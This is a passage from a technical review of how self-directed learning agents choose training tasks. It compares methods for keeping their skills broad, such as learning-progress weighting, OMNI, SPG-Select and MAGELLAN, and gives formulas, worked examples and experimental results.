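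They define generality by comparison. Agent X is more general than agent Y on a set of tasks if X reaches a required standard on more of them and is at least as good as Y on every task where Y reaches it. This is demanding, because an agent that gains breadth by getting worse at what it already does well doesn't become more general. In the example with three aptitudes, splitting one unit of time evenly gives results of 0.85, 0.51 and 0.15, while the best division gives 1.25, 0.56 and 0. If the standard is 0.1, the learner that splits its time evenly meets it in all three activities instead of two, but is worse at the first two, so neither learner is more general than the other.

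Open-ended learning also doesn't have to be broad. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that never stops producing things an observer considers novel. An agent that composed original piano music forever could meet this definition without learning to do anything else. The silverware agent would meet it only if the observer kept finding its new arrangements novel.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialisation is unavoidable and desirable. An agent that spreads finite energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, because an algorithm does well by making assumptions that suit only some problems. Similarly, a species that can live in many environments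 rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues say people are specialists too, and feel general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player by human standards but far weaker than a computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

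The reply is fair, but it has little bearing on the tasks an agent is likely to meet. The "no free lunch" theorem concerns all possible problems, most of which have no useful structure. Real tasks often have a lot in common, so practice on one can help with others, and a broad learner does not have to learn each one entirely separately. The resource argument is stronger. It is essentially Chiani's result, and it applies to any agent that runs out of time before it has learned everything.

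Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can quickly learn to exceed human performance at anything important, and they propose judging a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. An agent that specialised in a task because it was important would fit this proposal, but one that kept rearranging silverware because it had happened to start there would not, unless the practice also made it better at learning other things.

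### Indirect evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to have measured how narrowly progress-seeking agents specialise over very long runs. The concern rests on argument and indirect evidence. The *Crafter* comparison in *OMNI* is perhaps the closest to a direct test.

There is also evidence against narrow specialisation. In both the *Minecraft* study and the *Craftax* experiments of Pappalardo and colleagues, agents that followed learning progress did better across the full set of goals than agents that chose goals evenly. But both studies used a fixed list of goals, and no goal could contribute more than 100% success. Under these conditions, even a perfect maximiser of total competence would eventually become broad. A stronger test would include at least one domain where progress never stops, and run long enough to show whether the agents ever left it.

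There is better evidence that chance affects the order in which progress-seeking agents learn. It did so for the simulated arm that Colas and colleagues trained and for the robot on the play mat. But the arm later learned both placing and stacking, so its early luck did not make it a specialist. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) presents this variation in learning order as a strength, because it could explain why children develop differently.

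*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) shows how early luck can have lasting effects, although its learners did not use learning progress. Eight identical learners competed to predict cryptocurrency prices, weather, traffic and other data. In each round, all faced the same condition, such as a rising or falling market, and each chose one of five prediction methods. Only the winner learned from the round. Chance decided the first winners, but a learner that won a few rounds in a rising market got better at choosing methods for rising markets, which made it more likely to win in them again.

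Li measured specialisation from the shares α that a learner assigned to the *R* possible conditions, which rose for the conditions where it won:

specialisation = 1 − *H*(α) / log *R*,

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The index is 0 for equal shares and 1 when a single condition has the whole share. With four conditions, shares of 82%, 6%, 6% and 6% give about 0.52. After 500 rounds, the average was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. When Li added a bonus for performing well in a learner's preferred condition, the average rose to 0.75.

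The learners specialised because they competed and learned only when they won. An agent practising alone has no rivals and also learns from its failures. Li's learners also could not choose which condition to face, and the index measures where they had been winning, not how badly they would do in other conditions. The experiment therefore supports one part of the concern, that small early advantages can grow until initially identical learners have different specialities, but it does not show that learning progress has this effect.

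Specialisation also helped Li's learners as a group. Their predictions were 26.5% better on average than those of a group in which everyone used the single best method, because different learners did well in different conditions. An agent working alone does not get this benefit, because it has no other specialists to cover the remaining conditions.

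## Methods that keep the agent's skills broad

An agent that works alone has to cover the whole range of tasks itself. Belikov's energy limits and competitors would broaden its skills by changing its environment, but most methods change how the agent chooses tasks. These methods address different causes of narrowing: gains that keep growing in one domain, an endless supply of task variants, tasks with no record of progress, and forgetting.

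### A share of random practice

The simplest safeguard is to have the agent choose its task at random a fixed fraction ε of the time. With *N* tasks, each gets at least ε/*N* of the practice, however low its progress score. This gives the agent a chance to succeed for the first time at tasks it hasn't learned, and returns it to old skills often enough to detect when they decline.

This guarantee is weak when the list of goals is long. Pappalardo and colleagues' progress-following agent took on 64 goals at each decision and picked 20% of them at random from all 256, so a given goal came up at random about once in 20 decisions. Many random picks may also be useless. In the *Crafter* test of OMNI, 1,023 of the 1,128 tasks were beyond the agent, so picking tasks at random 20% of the time would have put 18% of all practice into tasks it could not learn.

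Reserving more practice for a task doesn't help if the agent lacks the skills that lead up to it. Pappalardo and colleagues reserved four of every 64 choices for the target goal when only one goal counted. The agent that followed plain progress still had no success at collecting 64 pieces of wood or placing a furnace.

How often an agent should return to old tasks depends on transfer, meaning how much training on other tasks improves its performance on the old ones. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept improving the model on the easier ones, so it could stop practising those. Transfer was much weaker in iGSM (synthetic mathematics problems) and KodCode (programming problems), where the model needed further practice on the easier levels. Reserving a fixed share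 of training for old tasks can therefore be wasteful in one subject and insufficient in another.

An agent can also explore whatever it has tried least. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small language models on six domains, including mathematics, science and questions about tables. Their rule adds a bonus of 0.2/√(*n* + 1) to the value of a domain that the model has practised *n* times, so the bonus is 0.2 for an untried domain and 0.02 for one practised 99 times. The model also works through all six domains five times at the start of each pass through the data. That takes 30 of roughly 94 training steps, which is practical with six domains but would not be with hundreds of tasks.

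### Weighting the tasks

A designer can correct an unbalanced task list by multiplying each task's progress by a weight. If 200 grasping tasks share a total weight of 1 and assembling a chair has a weight of 1, grasping no longer counts 200 times as much as assembly. However, someone has to recognise which tasks belong to the same family and choose the weights.

Fixed weights don't stop an agent from specialising when its gains keep growing. In the earlier example, the gains in two domains start at 0.10 and 0.09 and grow by 5% with every hour of practice. Doubling the weight of the slower domain would make the agent specialise in that one instead. Weights also can't help a task with no measured progress, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero.

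Task weights can instead change during training. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to tasks on which a language model performs badly and is improving little, to keep training from collapsing onto a single task. This is nearly the opposite of the learning-progress rule. It makes sense if every task is learnable, but it would make a robot arm keep practising tasks it can't learn, such as lifting an iron weight that is too heavy for it.

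Yang and colleagues give weight to domains that help the others. The value of a domain in their method is

0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability.

Learnability is high when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same question, so it resembles *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, more than it resembles learning progress. To measure transferability, the method compares the directions in which training on each domain moves the model's parameters. A domain scores highly if its direction is similar to those of the other domains. Training already computes these directions, so comparing them adds less than 1% to the running time.

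When the agent chose its practice by learnability alone, science questions took up about half of it by about step 60, despite the exploration bonus. This barely changed one model's average accuracy over three runs and lowered the other's.

| Choice of domain | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Learnability only | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| Learnability and transferability | 33.9% | 31.3% |

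The transfer term also helped when some domains had three times as much data as others. In that setting, the Qwen model reached 32.7% accuracy with the term, compared with 31.2% for learnability alone and 30.8% for random choice.

Transferability measures only the immediate effects of practice, so it can miss a task whose benefits come later. It could also fail on a list with many near-identical tasks. Two hundred grasping tasks, for example, would push the parameters in similar directions and all get high scores as a result. This problem did not arise with six quite different domains.

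### Rewards that grow more slowly

The specialist with three perfect skills and the generalist with six half-learned ones had the same total competence because every percentage point counted equally. If the agent instead adds up the square roots of its success rates, the specialist still scores 3, but the generalist scores 6 × √0.5, or about 4.2. Any function that flattens as competence rises has a similar effect. A small gain in a skill raises the total by about the size of the gain times the function's slope at the agent's current level, so improving a weak skill raises the total more than improving a strong one by the same amount.

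This can prevent lock-in when gains keep growing. Suppose the same two domains, A and B, have their original gains of 0.10 and 0.09, and the reward for a domain is log(1 + *x*), where *x* is the competence the agent has gained there. The first hour on B is then always worth 0.086.

| Hours already spent on A | Next gain in A | Next reward from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.091 |
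| 2 | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.084 |

The gains in A are still rising, but the reward is falling, so after three hours the agent switches to B and then alternates between the two. After 20 hours, it has spent 11 on A and 9 on B. Its total competence has grown by 2.41 points, 27% less than the 3.31 it would have gained by staying in A.

The function has to flatten quickly enough to offset the growth. If a square root replaced the logarithm, the reward for another hour in a domain would fall for about the first 14 hours of practice there and then rise, so the agent would eventually settle in one domain.

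The reweighting function in OpenAI's *Minecraft* study is a practical version of this idea, since the first ten percentage points of success take up half of its scale. Zhang and colleagues used the same function in OMNI and found that it undervalues progress on tasks that random actions often complete. The agent starts these tasks with a high success rate, where further improvement scores less. A rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.69, while a rise from 30% to 50% scores only 0.11. They therefore normalised each success rate against the rate that random actions achieve.

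Diminishing rewards for progress on each task can make the problem of endless variants worse if they are applied to each task separately, because every new arrangement of silverware starts at zero, where progress is rewarded most. To avoid this, the designer would have to apply the diminishing rewards to a whole family of tasks. The agent also has little reason to perfect a skill, which is a drawback if it needs to be reliable.

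### SPG-Select and the weakest skills

In November 2026, Qijin Zhang and colleagues introduced SPG-Select, a method that favours progress in an agent's weakest skills. Their agents run on a language model with fixed parameters and learn by writing down lessons from their attempts and consulting them later.

SPG-Select describes an agent by a profile of four numbers between 0 and 1, each an estimate of one underlying skill. Nobody names the skills or scores them directly. The method infers them from successes and failures using item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. If *s* is the profile, *a* shows how much a task depends on each skill and *d* is the task's difficulty, then

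probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *a* · *s*)).

After each attempt, the method updates the profile and treats the change in each skill, δₖ, as its progress. Each skill has a weight that grows with its distance from 1:

*g*ₖ = exp((1 − *s*ₖ)/γ) / Σⱼ exp((1 − *s*ⱼ)/γ), with γ = 0.1,

and the reward is Σ *g*ₖδₖ. Suppose an agent has only two skills, at 0.8 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A task that would raise the strong skill by 0.10 is worth about 0.005, while one that would raise the weak skill by 0.02 is worth 0.019. The agent picks the second task, although its progress is five times slower.

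Before each choice, SPG-Select predicts this reward for every task and adds a bonus for tasks whose effects are uncertain. Every 50 rounds, it discards the data it uses for these predictions so that outdated observations do not build up.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They combined it with three systems for storing lessons: SkillRL, ExpeL and Shared Reflexion. The table gives success rates on new tasks. The first two columns of results are averages over three runs. The last two come from a single run in which the researchers removed the gap weighting by giving all four skills equal weight.

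| Setting | Even choice | SPG-Select | Equal weights, one run | SPG-Select, same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, SkillRL | 57.7% | 59.2% | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| ALFWorld, ExpeL | 26.1% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.8% |
| ALFWorld, Shared Reflexion | 30.1% | 36.3% | 20.9% | 39.6% |
| WebShop, SkillRL | 34.7% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| WebShop, ExpeL | 19.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| WebShop, Shared Reflexion | 18.3% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 21.2% |

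The gap weighting helped in all six settings, but the evidence for it is weak. On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, the gain was three tasks with SkillRL and two with ExpeL. Only the gain with Shared Reflexion was large, at 25 tasks, and it comes from one run.

The ALFWorld results for each kind of task give some idea of breadth. With ExpeL, SPG-Select beat choosing tasks evenly on all six kinds, and with Shared Reflexion on five. With SkillRL, it did better on two, worse on two and the same on two. On the shopping tasks with ExpeL, slightly more purchases met every requirement, but the average score with partial credit fell from 56.0% to 47.2%.

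SPG-Select also needs a lot of data before it can choose anything. The agent spent the first 40% of its practice on evenly chosen tasks so that the method could fit its models. The profile can also change without any learning, since a lucky success raises the estimate of a skill. To check this, the researchers tested an agent before and after a single update to its stored lessons, in 50 experiments. The reward was positive in all 50, and success on the test tasks rose in 36 and stayed the same in 14. Because the reward was never zero or negative, these results can't show whether a low reward correctly indicates a lack of progress.

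If several variants depend on the same skill, improving at one should lower the weight on all of them, so SPG-Select may partly protect against endless variants. But it doesn't give a task more weight for making other tasks learnable.

### OMNI and a language model's judgement

OMNI, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, addresses endless variants by adding a language model to a curriculum based on absolute learning progress. The model judges which tasks are interesting, given a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and some examples of good judgements. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's share of practice by 0.001. In the earlier *Crafter* calculation, rejecting all 90 repeats would cut their share of practice from 86% to less than 1%.

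The researchers compared OMNI with even choice among tasks and with learning progress alone in three environments. GPT-3 made the judgements in *Crafter* and GPT-4 in the other two. In BabyAI, a grid of small rooms, the agent had to follow up to five instructions in sequence, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. Many of the 1,364 tasks were very hard. AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

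The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at 20% success in *Crafter* and BabyAI, and at 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Environment | Even choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crafter*, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| *Crafter*, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In *Crafter*, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. An agent that has learned to collect wood and make tools can presumably collect five pieces of wood with little extra training. OMNI did about as well as an ideal filter that the researchers built for comparison. It kept its advantage when the distracting tasks were combinations of interesting tasks, or the same tasks under different names.

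The kitchen result is weaker evidence about filtering. The agent that followed learning progress alone chose from randomly generated tasks, most of them too hard, while OMNI's agent chose from GPT-4's suggestions, so the comparison shows that GPT-4 proposed better tasks than a random generator. The researchers also tested agents only on tasks that had come up in training, so the two agents' counts may be based on different lists of tasks.

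One objection to OMNI is that it relies on human taste. The researchers decided which *Crafter* tasks were interesting, and the language model learned its preferences from human writing. A task that bores people may still be useful to an agent. For example, Pappalardo and colleagues' agent learned to collect 64 pieces of wood by first practising smaller amounts, and OMNI filters out numerical repeats of this kind. People may also undervalue skills that suit a robot's body but not their own.

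Zhang and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because trivial behaviour can satisfy every formula for novelty or diversity that researchers have tried, whereas people can often recognise a worthwhile task even when they can't define one. They also expect that an agent optimising hard for the model's approval would find flaws in the model, and they suggest correcting it with further human feedback. Human taste is a reasonable guide for a household robot, because its skills are meant to be useful to people. The objection is stronger for an agent meant to discover things people have not thought of.

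### Diversity Progress

Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, measure progress for the whole set of skills instead of one skill at a time. Their agent starts with skills that have labels but no descriptions. A second network, the discriminator, takes the agent's state as input and estimates the probability *q* that each skill produced it. The agent earns reward when its behavior makes its current skill easy to identify, so the skills should become different from one another.

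The discriminator's error is 1 − *q* for the skill the agent is following and *q* for each of the others. Diversity Progress is the fall in this error, averaged over all the skills:

DP = (1/*N*) Σ (earlier average error for skill *i* − recent average error for skill *i*).

Suppose there are three skills and the discriminator at first gives each a probability of 1/3. The errors are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.44. After some practice, the discriminator gives the correct skill 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so the average error falls to 0.13. The agent credits this drop of 0.31 to the skill it was practising. It then uses a softmax to choose skills with high scores more often.

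Diversity Progress addresses a failure of an earlier system, VIC, which learned which skills to practise from the same reward that trained the skills, and soon practised only a handful. VIC's successor, DIAYN, avoided this by choosing skills evenly, which wastes practice on skills that are not improving. Lintunen and colleagues tested Diversity Progress on an agent with 20 skills in three simulated environments, with five runs in each. The agent did not narrow to a few skills as VIC did. In one environment, a simulated running robot, its skills also became distinct earlier than DIAYN's, although DIAYN's eventually did too.

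This is a small proof of concept, and the softmax temperature may account for some of the protection because it also controls how evenly the agent chooses skills. The method needs a discriminator, but agents of this type already have one. It counts only improvement, so a skill that is losing its distinctness scores low, and the researchers plan to try absolute progress instead. Distinct skills also aren't necessarily useful. Twenty small steps in different directions could be easy to tell apart, as in Belikov's example of the agent in a circle.

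### Expected prediction error

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman derives expected prediction error, the score described earlier, from a sum of prediction errors over time. The agent receives a reward *R* of 1 when it is at its goal and 0 otherwise. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the total future reward the agent can really expect from there, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent doesn't know *V* but has an estimate of it, *V̂*. At each step, its prediction error is

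δₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ) + γ*V̂*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V̂*(*s*ₜ),

which is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. The expected prediction error of a goal, *U*, is the expected sum of these errors:

*U*(*s*₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …].

Substituting the definition of δₜ gives three sums:

- the rewards, *R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …
- plus the estimates for the next states, γ*V̂*(*s*₁) + γ²*V̂*(*s*₂) + …
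- minus the estimates for the current states, *V̂*(*s*₀) + γ*V̂*(*s*₁) + γ²*V̂*(*s*₂) + …

The expected value of the rewards is *V*(*s*₀) by definition. Every estimate except *V̂*(*s*₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to

*U*(*s*₀) = *V*(*s*₀) − *V̂*(*s*₀).

For this to work, the estimates must be bounded, so that the final leftover term, γ*ᵀV̂*(*s*_T), shrinks to zero. They must also stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, or the matching terms won't cancel.

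Suppose the goal is two steps away, the episode ends there and γ is 0.9. The true value at the start is 0.9² = 0.81. The agent's estimates are 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after one step and 0.7 at the goal. Its errors are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.30, and the discounted sum is 0.04 + 0.027 + 0.243 = 0.31, which equals 0.81 − 0.5.

The score is zero once the agent has learned the route and its estimate has risen to 0.81. Gershman compares this to a maze, where an agent that maximised value would keep retracing the path to the exit, while one that maximised expected prediction error would look for something new. The score is also zero for a fair coin once the agent correctly expects to win half the time.

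Gershman also considers a mixture of the two motives, for agents that should still prefer valuable goals after learning about them:

α*V* + (1 − α)*U* = *V* − (1 − α)*V̂*.

This gives the agent some reason to choose mastered goals again. With α = 0.2, a mastered goal with a value of 0.9 scores 0.18. A new goal with a true value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.2 scores 0.14, so the agent would return to the mastered goal.

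The main practical difficulty is that *V* is unknown. To choose a goal, the agent has to predict how far its own estimate is too low, but if it could do that accurately, it could correct the estimate. An overconfident agent gives negative scores to the goals it overestimates, so it avoids the practice that would show its mistake. The same happens when the agent has forgotten a skill but still believes it can perform it. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm, and nobody has tested it at scale.

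### Comparing the methods

Designers can combine these methods, and some already do. For example, OMNI adds its filter to absolute learning progress, and SPG-Select includes an exploration bonus. The table covers only what each method adds to a basic progress rule. It also includes the downstream-value and feasibility estimates that Pappalardo and colleagues obtained from a language model. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work, because few experiments have tested a method against a single cause.

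| Method | Growing gains in one domain | Endless variants | No progress yet | Forgetting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random share | Partly | No | Slowly | Partly | Practice on mastered or impossible tasks |
| Fixed task weights | No | Yes, if each family shares a weight | No | No | Someone must choose the weights |
| Transfer weights | Partly | No | No | Partly | Comparing parameter updates |
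| Flattening reward | Yes, if it flattens fast enough | No, may worsen it | No | Partly | Lower total competence |
| SPG-Select | Yes | Partly | Partly, through its bonus | Partly | Long warm-up |
| OMNI | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on human taste |
| Diversity Progress | Partly | Partly | No | No | Training a discriminator |
| Expected prediction error | Partly | No | Only if the agent can foresee success | No | Predicting its own underestimates |
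| Downstream value and feasibility | No | No | Yes, if the judgements are right | No | Depends on a language model's knowledge |

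## Language-model agents that choose their own training tasks

OMNI and the *Craftax* study used a language model to advise an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. When the agent itself runs on a language model, anyone can give it a new task by writing a sentence, so the list of tasks can grow to thousands or millions.

Suppose an agent has 25,000 tasks and 500,000 attempts. If it divides the attempts evenly, each task gets 20, but a single comparison between two 20-attempt windows requires 40. The agent could instead test itself on every task at regular intervals, but testing each task once for every 1,000 practice attempts would take 25 times as many attempts as the practice. A designer could sort the tasks into groups and keep one record per group, but a shared record can hide large differences between tasks, and practice in one group gives the agent no information about the others.

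The remaining option is to predict progress on a task from progress on similar tasks. SPG-Select makes these predictions using numerical summaries of the task descriptions. *MAGELLAN* trains the agent's own language model to make them.

### Predicting success on untried goals

In MAGELLAN, a goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, such as growing a lion in a room that contains water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. The method works as follows:

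1. A copy of the language model reads the goal and turns it into a list of numbers. A small network turns these into a predicted probability of success, *C*(*g*).
2. The agent attempts goals and records whether it succeeded. At intervals, the method adjusts the predictor to fit the latest 5,000 outcomes, giving recent ones more weight. The penalty is −log *C*(*g*) after a success and −log(1 − *C*(*g*)) after a failure.
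3. The method saves the predictor after each adjustment and keeps the last 100 versions.
4. To estimate progress on a goal, it gives the same description to the newest and oldest versions and computes |*C*_new(*g*) − *C*_old(*g*)|.
5. The agent picks goals in proportion to this estimate. It also makes some choices at random, and their share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Suppose the agent has been learning to grow carrots, and its predicted success rate for carrots has risen from 10% to 70%. The description of a tomato goal produces numbers similar to those for carrots, so the predicted success rate for tomatoes might rise from 10% to 50% even though the agent has never tried to grow them. The tomato goal then shows 40 percentage points of progress, and the agent will probably try it soon. A separate record for each goal would show no progress on tomatoes.

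Comparing two predictors also avoids having to rerun an old policy to measure its performance. But the estimate depends on the predictor's accuracy, and sharing progress between similar goals could make the problem of endless variants worse, because two hundred ways of grasping an object could all show progress after the agent had practised a few of them.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a small text world built for the purpose. The agent can pick things up, water a seed to grow a plant, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to a young carnivore. Picking something up takes at least two actions, and growing a carnivore takes at least ten. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water. Only about 30 involved growing a carnivore.

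After 500,000 episodes, agents using MAGELLAN had reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal. The other two methods that needed no help from a designer, choosing evenly among goals and keeping a separate progress record for each goal, did not reach this level. Agents with separate records mostly chose goals they had already met, stayed with one kind for a long time before moving to the next, and never mastered the carnivore goals.

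Agents that used the designer's groups learned faster than those using MAGELLAN, although the two methods estimated competence about equally well. The difference came from the goals the agents chose at random. The designer had put all the impossible goals into one of five groups, so agents that picked a random group got an impossible goal one time in five. Agents using MAGELLAN picked from individual goals instead, and got an impossible one four times in five.

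The predictor also worked for goals the agent had never practised. Its average error on them was 11 percentage points, compared with 9 for the designer's groups and 53 for separate records, which put success on any new goal at 0%. The error for carnivores was 30 points because the predictor overestimated how well the agent would handle new scenes.

The language model's existing knowledge of which words are related was not enough. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network on top of it, the agent got no further than growing plants. The predictor had to learn which goals were alike for this particular agent, and by the end of training it had grouped many impossible goals by what was missing from the scene.

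MAGELLAN therefore helps with an untried task if the task resembles something the agent is currently learning. The researchers tested this by replacing every goal with a new one partway through training. When the agent was still learning about carnivores, it continued with the new carnivore goals and did about as well as an agent with the designer's groups. When it had mastered plants and showed no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and an agent with the designer's groups made new progress sooner. All the tests started from a single training run. The agent also had only about 250 million parameters, and the researchers advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

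### Problem categories as bandit arms

With fewer and larger categories, an agent can keep a record for each. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats each category of problems as an arm of a bandit while a language model trains by reinforcement learning. A category can be a difficulty level, a kind of puzzle or a combination of the two. At each training step, the method samples categories using a softmax over their current values, then draws problems from them at random. Each category's value is a running average of its rewards, as in one of the methods Matiisen and colleagues tried.

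The reward is the average absolute advantage. In GRPO, the advantage of an attempt is its score minus the average for all attempts at the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a wrong one has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The average size is therefore

*p*√((1 − *p*)/*p*) + (1 − *p*)√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

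This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues chose it because larger advantages produce larger changes to the model's parameters, but a large change is not necessarily an improvement. The formula is a flatter version of the *p*(1 − *p*) shortcut, and it also gives the highest score to predicting fair coin tosses, which the model can't learn to do better.

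*Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses nearly the same bandit with a measure of actual progress. It sorts questions into categories by how many reasoning steps they need, tests the model at intervals, and rewards each category with its current accuracy minus a running average of its past accuracy. If accuracy stays at 50%, this reward falls to zero, while the absolute advantage can stay at its maximum. The disadvantage is that the model has to be tested repeatedly.

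Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the solver has to find a calculation that reaches a target number. In Zebra puzzles, the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in ARC-1D, the solver finds the rule behind three examples. The researchers trained the models on three difficulty levels and kept a harder fourth for testing. They also trained the models on school competition mathematics and tested them on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

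| Harder test problems | 3B, random choice | 3B, adaptive choice | 7B, random choice | 7B, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The smaller model gained on every test, while the larger one gained on two and lost slightly on two. The AIME gains amount to about one problem out of 30. On the puzzle levels that the models had practised, the two methods differed by at most 3 percentage points.

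In another experiment, the smaller model trained on all three kinds of puzzle at once, with nine categories to choose from. On the hardest levels, it scored 42.8% on Countdown with adaptive choice and 41.8% with random choice, 31.2% and 25.4% on Zebra puzzles, and 32.7% and 25.1% on ARC-1D. With random choice, its accuracy on Countdown also collapsed partway through training. Adaptive choice therefore helped a single model keep several skills. However, the model with adaptive choice did worse on each kind of puzzle than the models trained on that kind alone, presumably because it had to divide its training among all three.

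### When another model sets the tasks

Both methods choose from a fixed list. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that can practise without one. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model that plays three-dimensional video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. A second Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that is "likely to be achievable". A third scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

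The task setter chooses tasks based more on the agent's competence than on its learning progress. It receives the agent's evaluation results and concentrates on the agent's weaker skills. The researchers mention that the task setter could also look for tasks likely to bring learning progress, but they describe no experiment that measured progress and used it to choose tasks.

The researchers tried the system in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. The agent struggled with the crafting menu at first, so the task setter gave it more crafting tasks until it learned to use the menu. Afterwards, with people giving it instructions, the agent got much further than it had before and built a shelter within an hour. The researchers did not compare this task setter with choosing tasks at random or fixing them in advance, so the result shows that the agent can learn from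 its own practice but not how much the choice of tasks contributed.

In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) trained teams of units to fight the built-in opponent in *StarCraft II*. After each stage of training, a video-language model received a recording of up to ten seconds of play, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then proposed the next task from 12 maps and 10 difficulty levels. Running the model took about 1% of the total computing time.

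The recording can show improvement that the win rate misses. In one case, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so any measure based on wins would have shown no progress. The video-language model kept the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. People seem to follow this kind of hidden progress in the alchemy game. It is less clear whether the model recognised it. The model had been instructed not to repeat a combination of map and difficulty, so its choice may have been a mistake that happened to help.

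Those instructions also told the model to move to something harder or different when the win rate was above about 70%, and to something easier or different when it was below about 30%. The method therefore partly selects tasks of intermediate difficulty, and it relies on a model's judgement instead of measuring progress.

Relying on a model's judgement could itself narrow the curriculum. Most of the language models that Molinaro and colleagues tested in the alchemy game chose narrowly or performed poorly. Asking them to reason step by step, or to act as the students in the original experiment, helped only a little. The models also still differed from people when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. But these models were choosing goals in a game, not planning another agent's training. A task setter that sees evaluation results and has instructions to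 work on weak skills might choose more widely.

### Effects on untrained tasks

Most measurements of breadth use tasks that closely resemble the practised ones. In Little-Zoo, the method with separate records predicted 0% success for every new goal, so its errors show how often its agents succeeded. Averaged over training, they achieved 98% of new goals that involved picking something up, 78% of plant goals, 34% of herbivore goals and no carnivore goals. They transferred almost all of what they had learned about easy goals to new scenes.

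Pantè and colleagues tested whether earlier practice made new *StarCraft* maps easier to learn. Each team trained on a sequence of tasks, then practiced for 10 million steps on each of three maps it had never seen. The table gives the average win rate over five runs. Marines, stalkers and zealots are types of unit.

| How the earlier tasks were chosen | 10 marines against 11 marines | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
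|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tasks | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| By a numerical score (better of two) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| By the model, without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| By the model, with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Video made a large difference on two maps and almost none on the marine map. On the marine map, the video-guided teams did as well as the others even though they had practiced with marines only in their first task, while marines appeared in about 70% of the random tasks.

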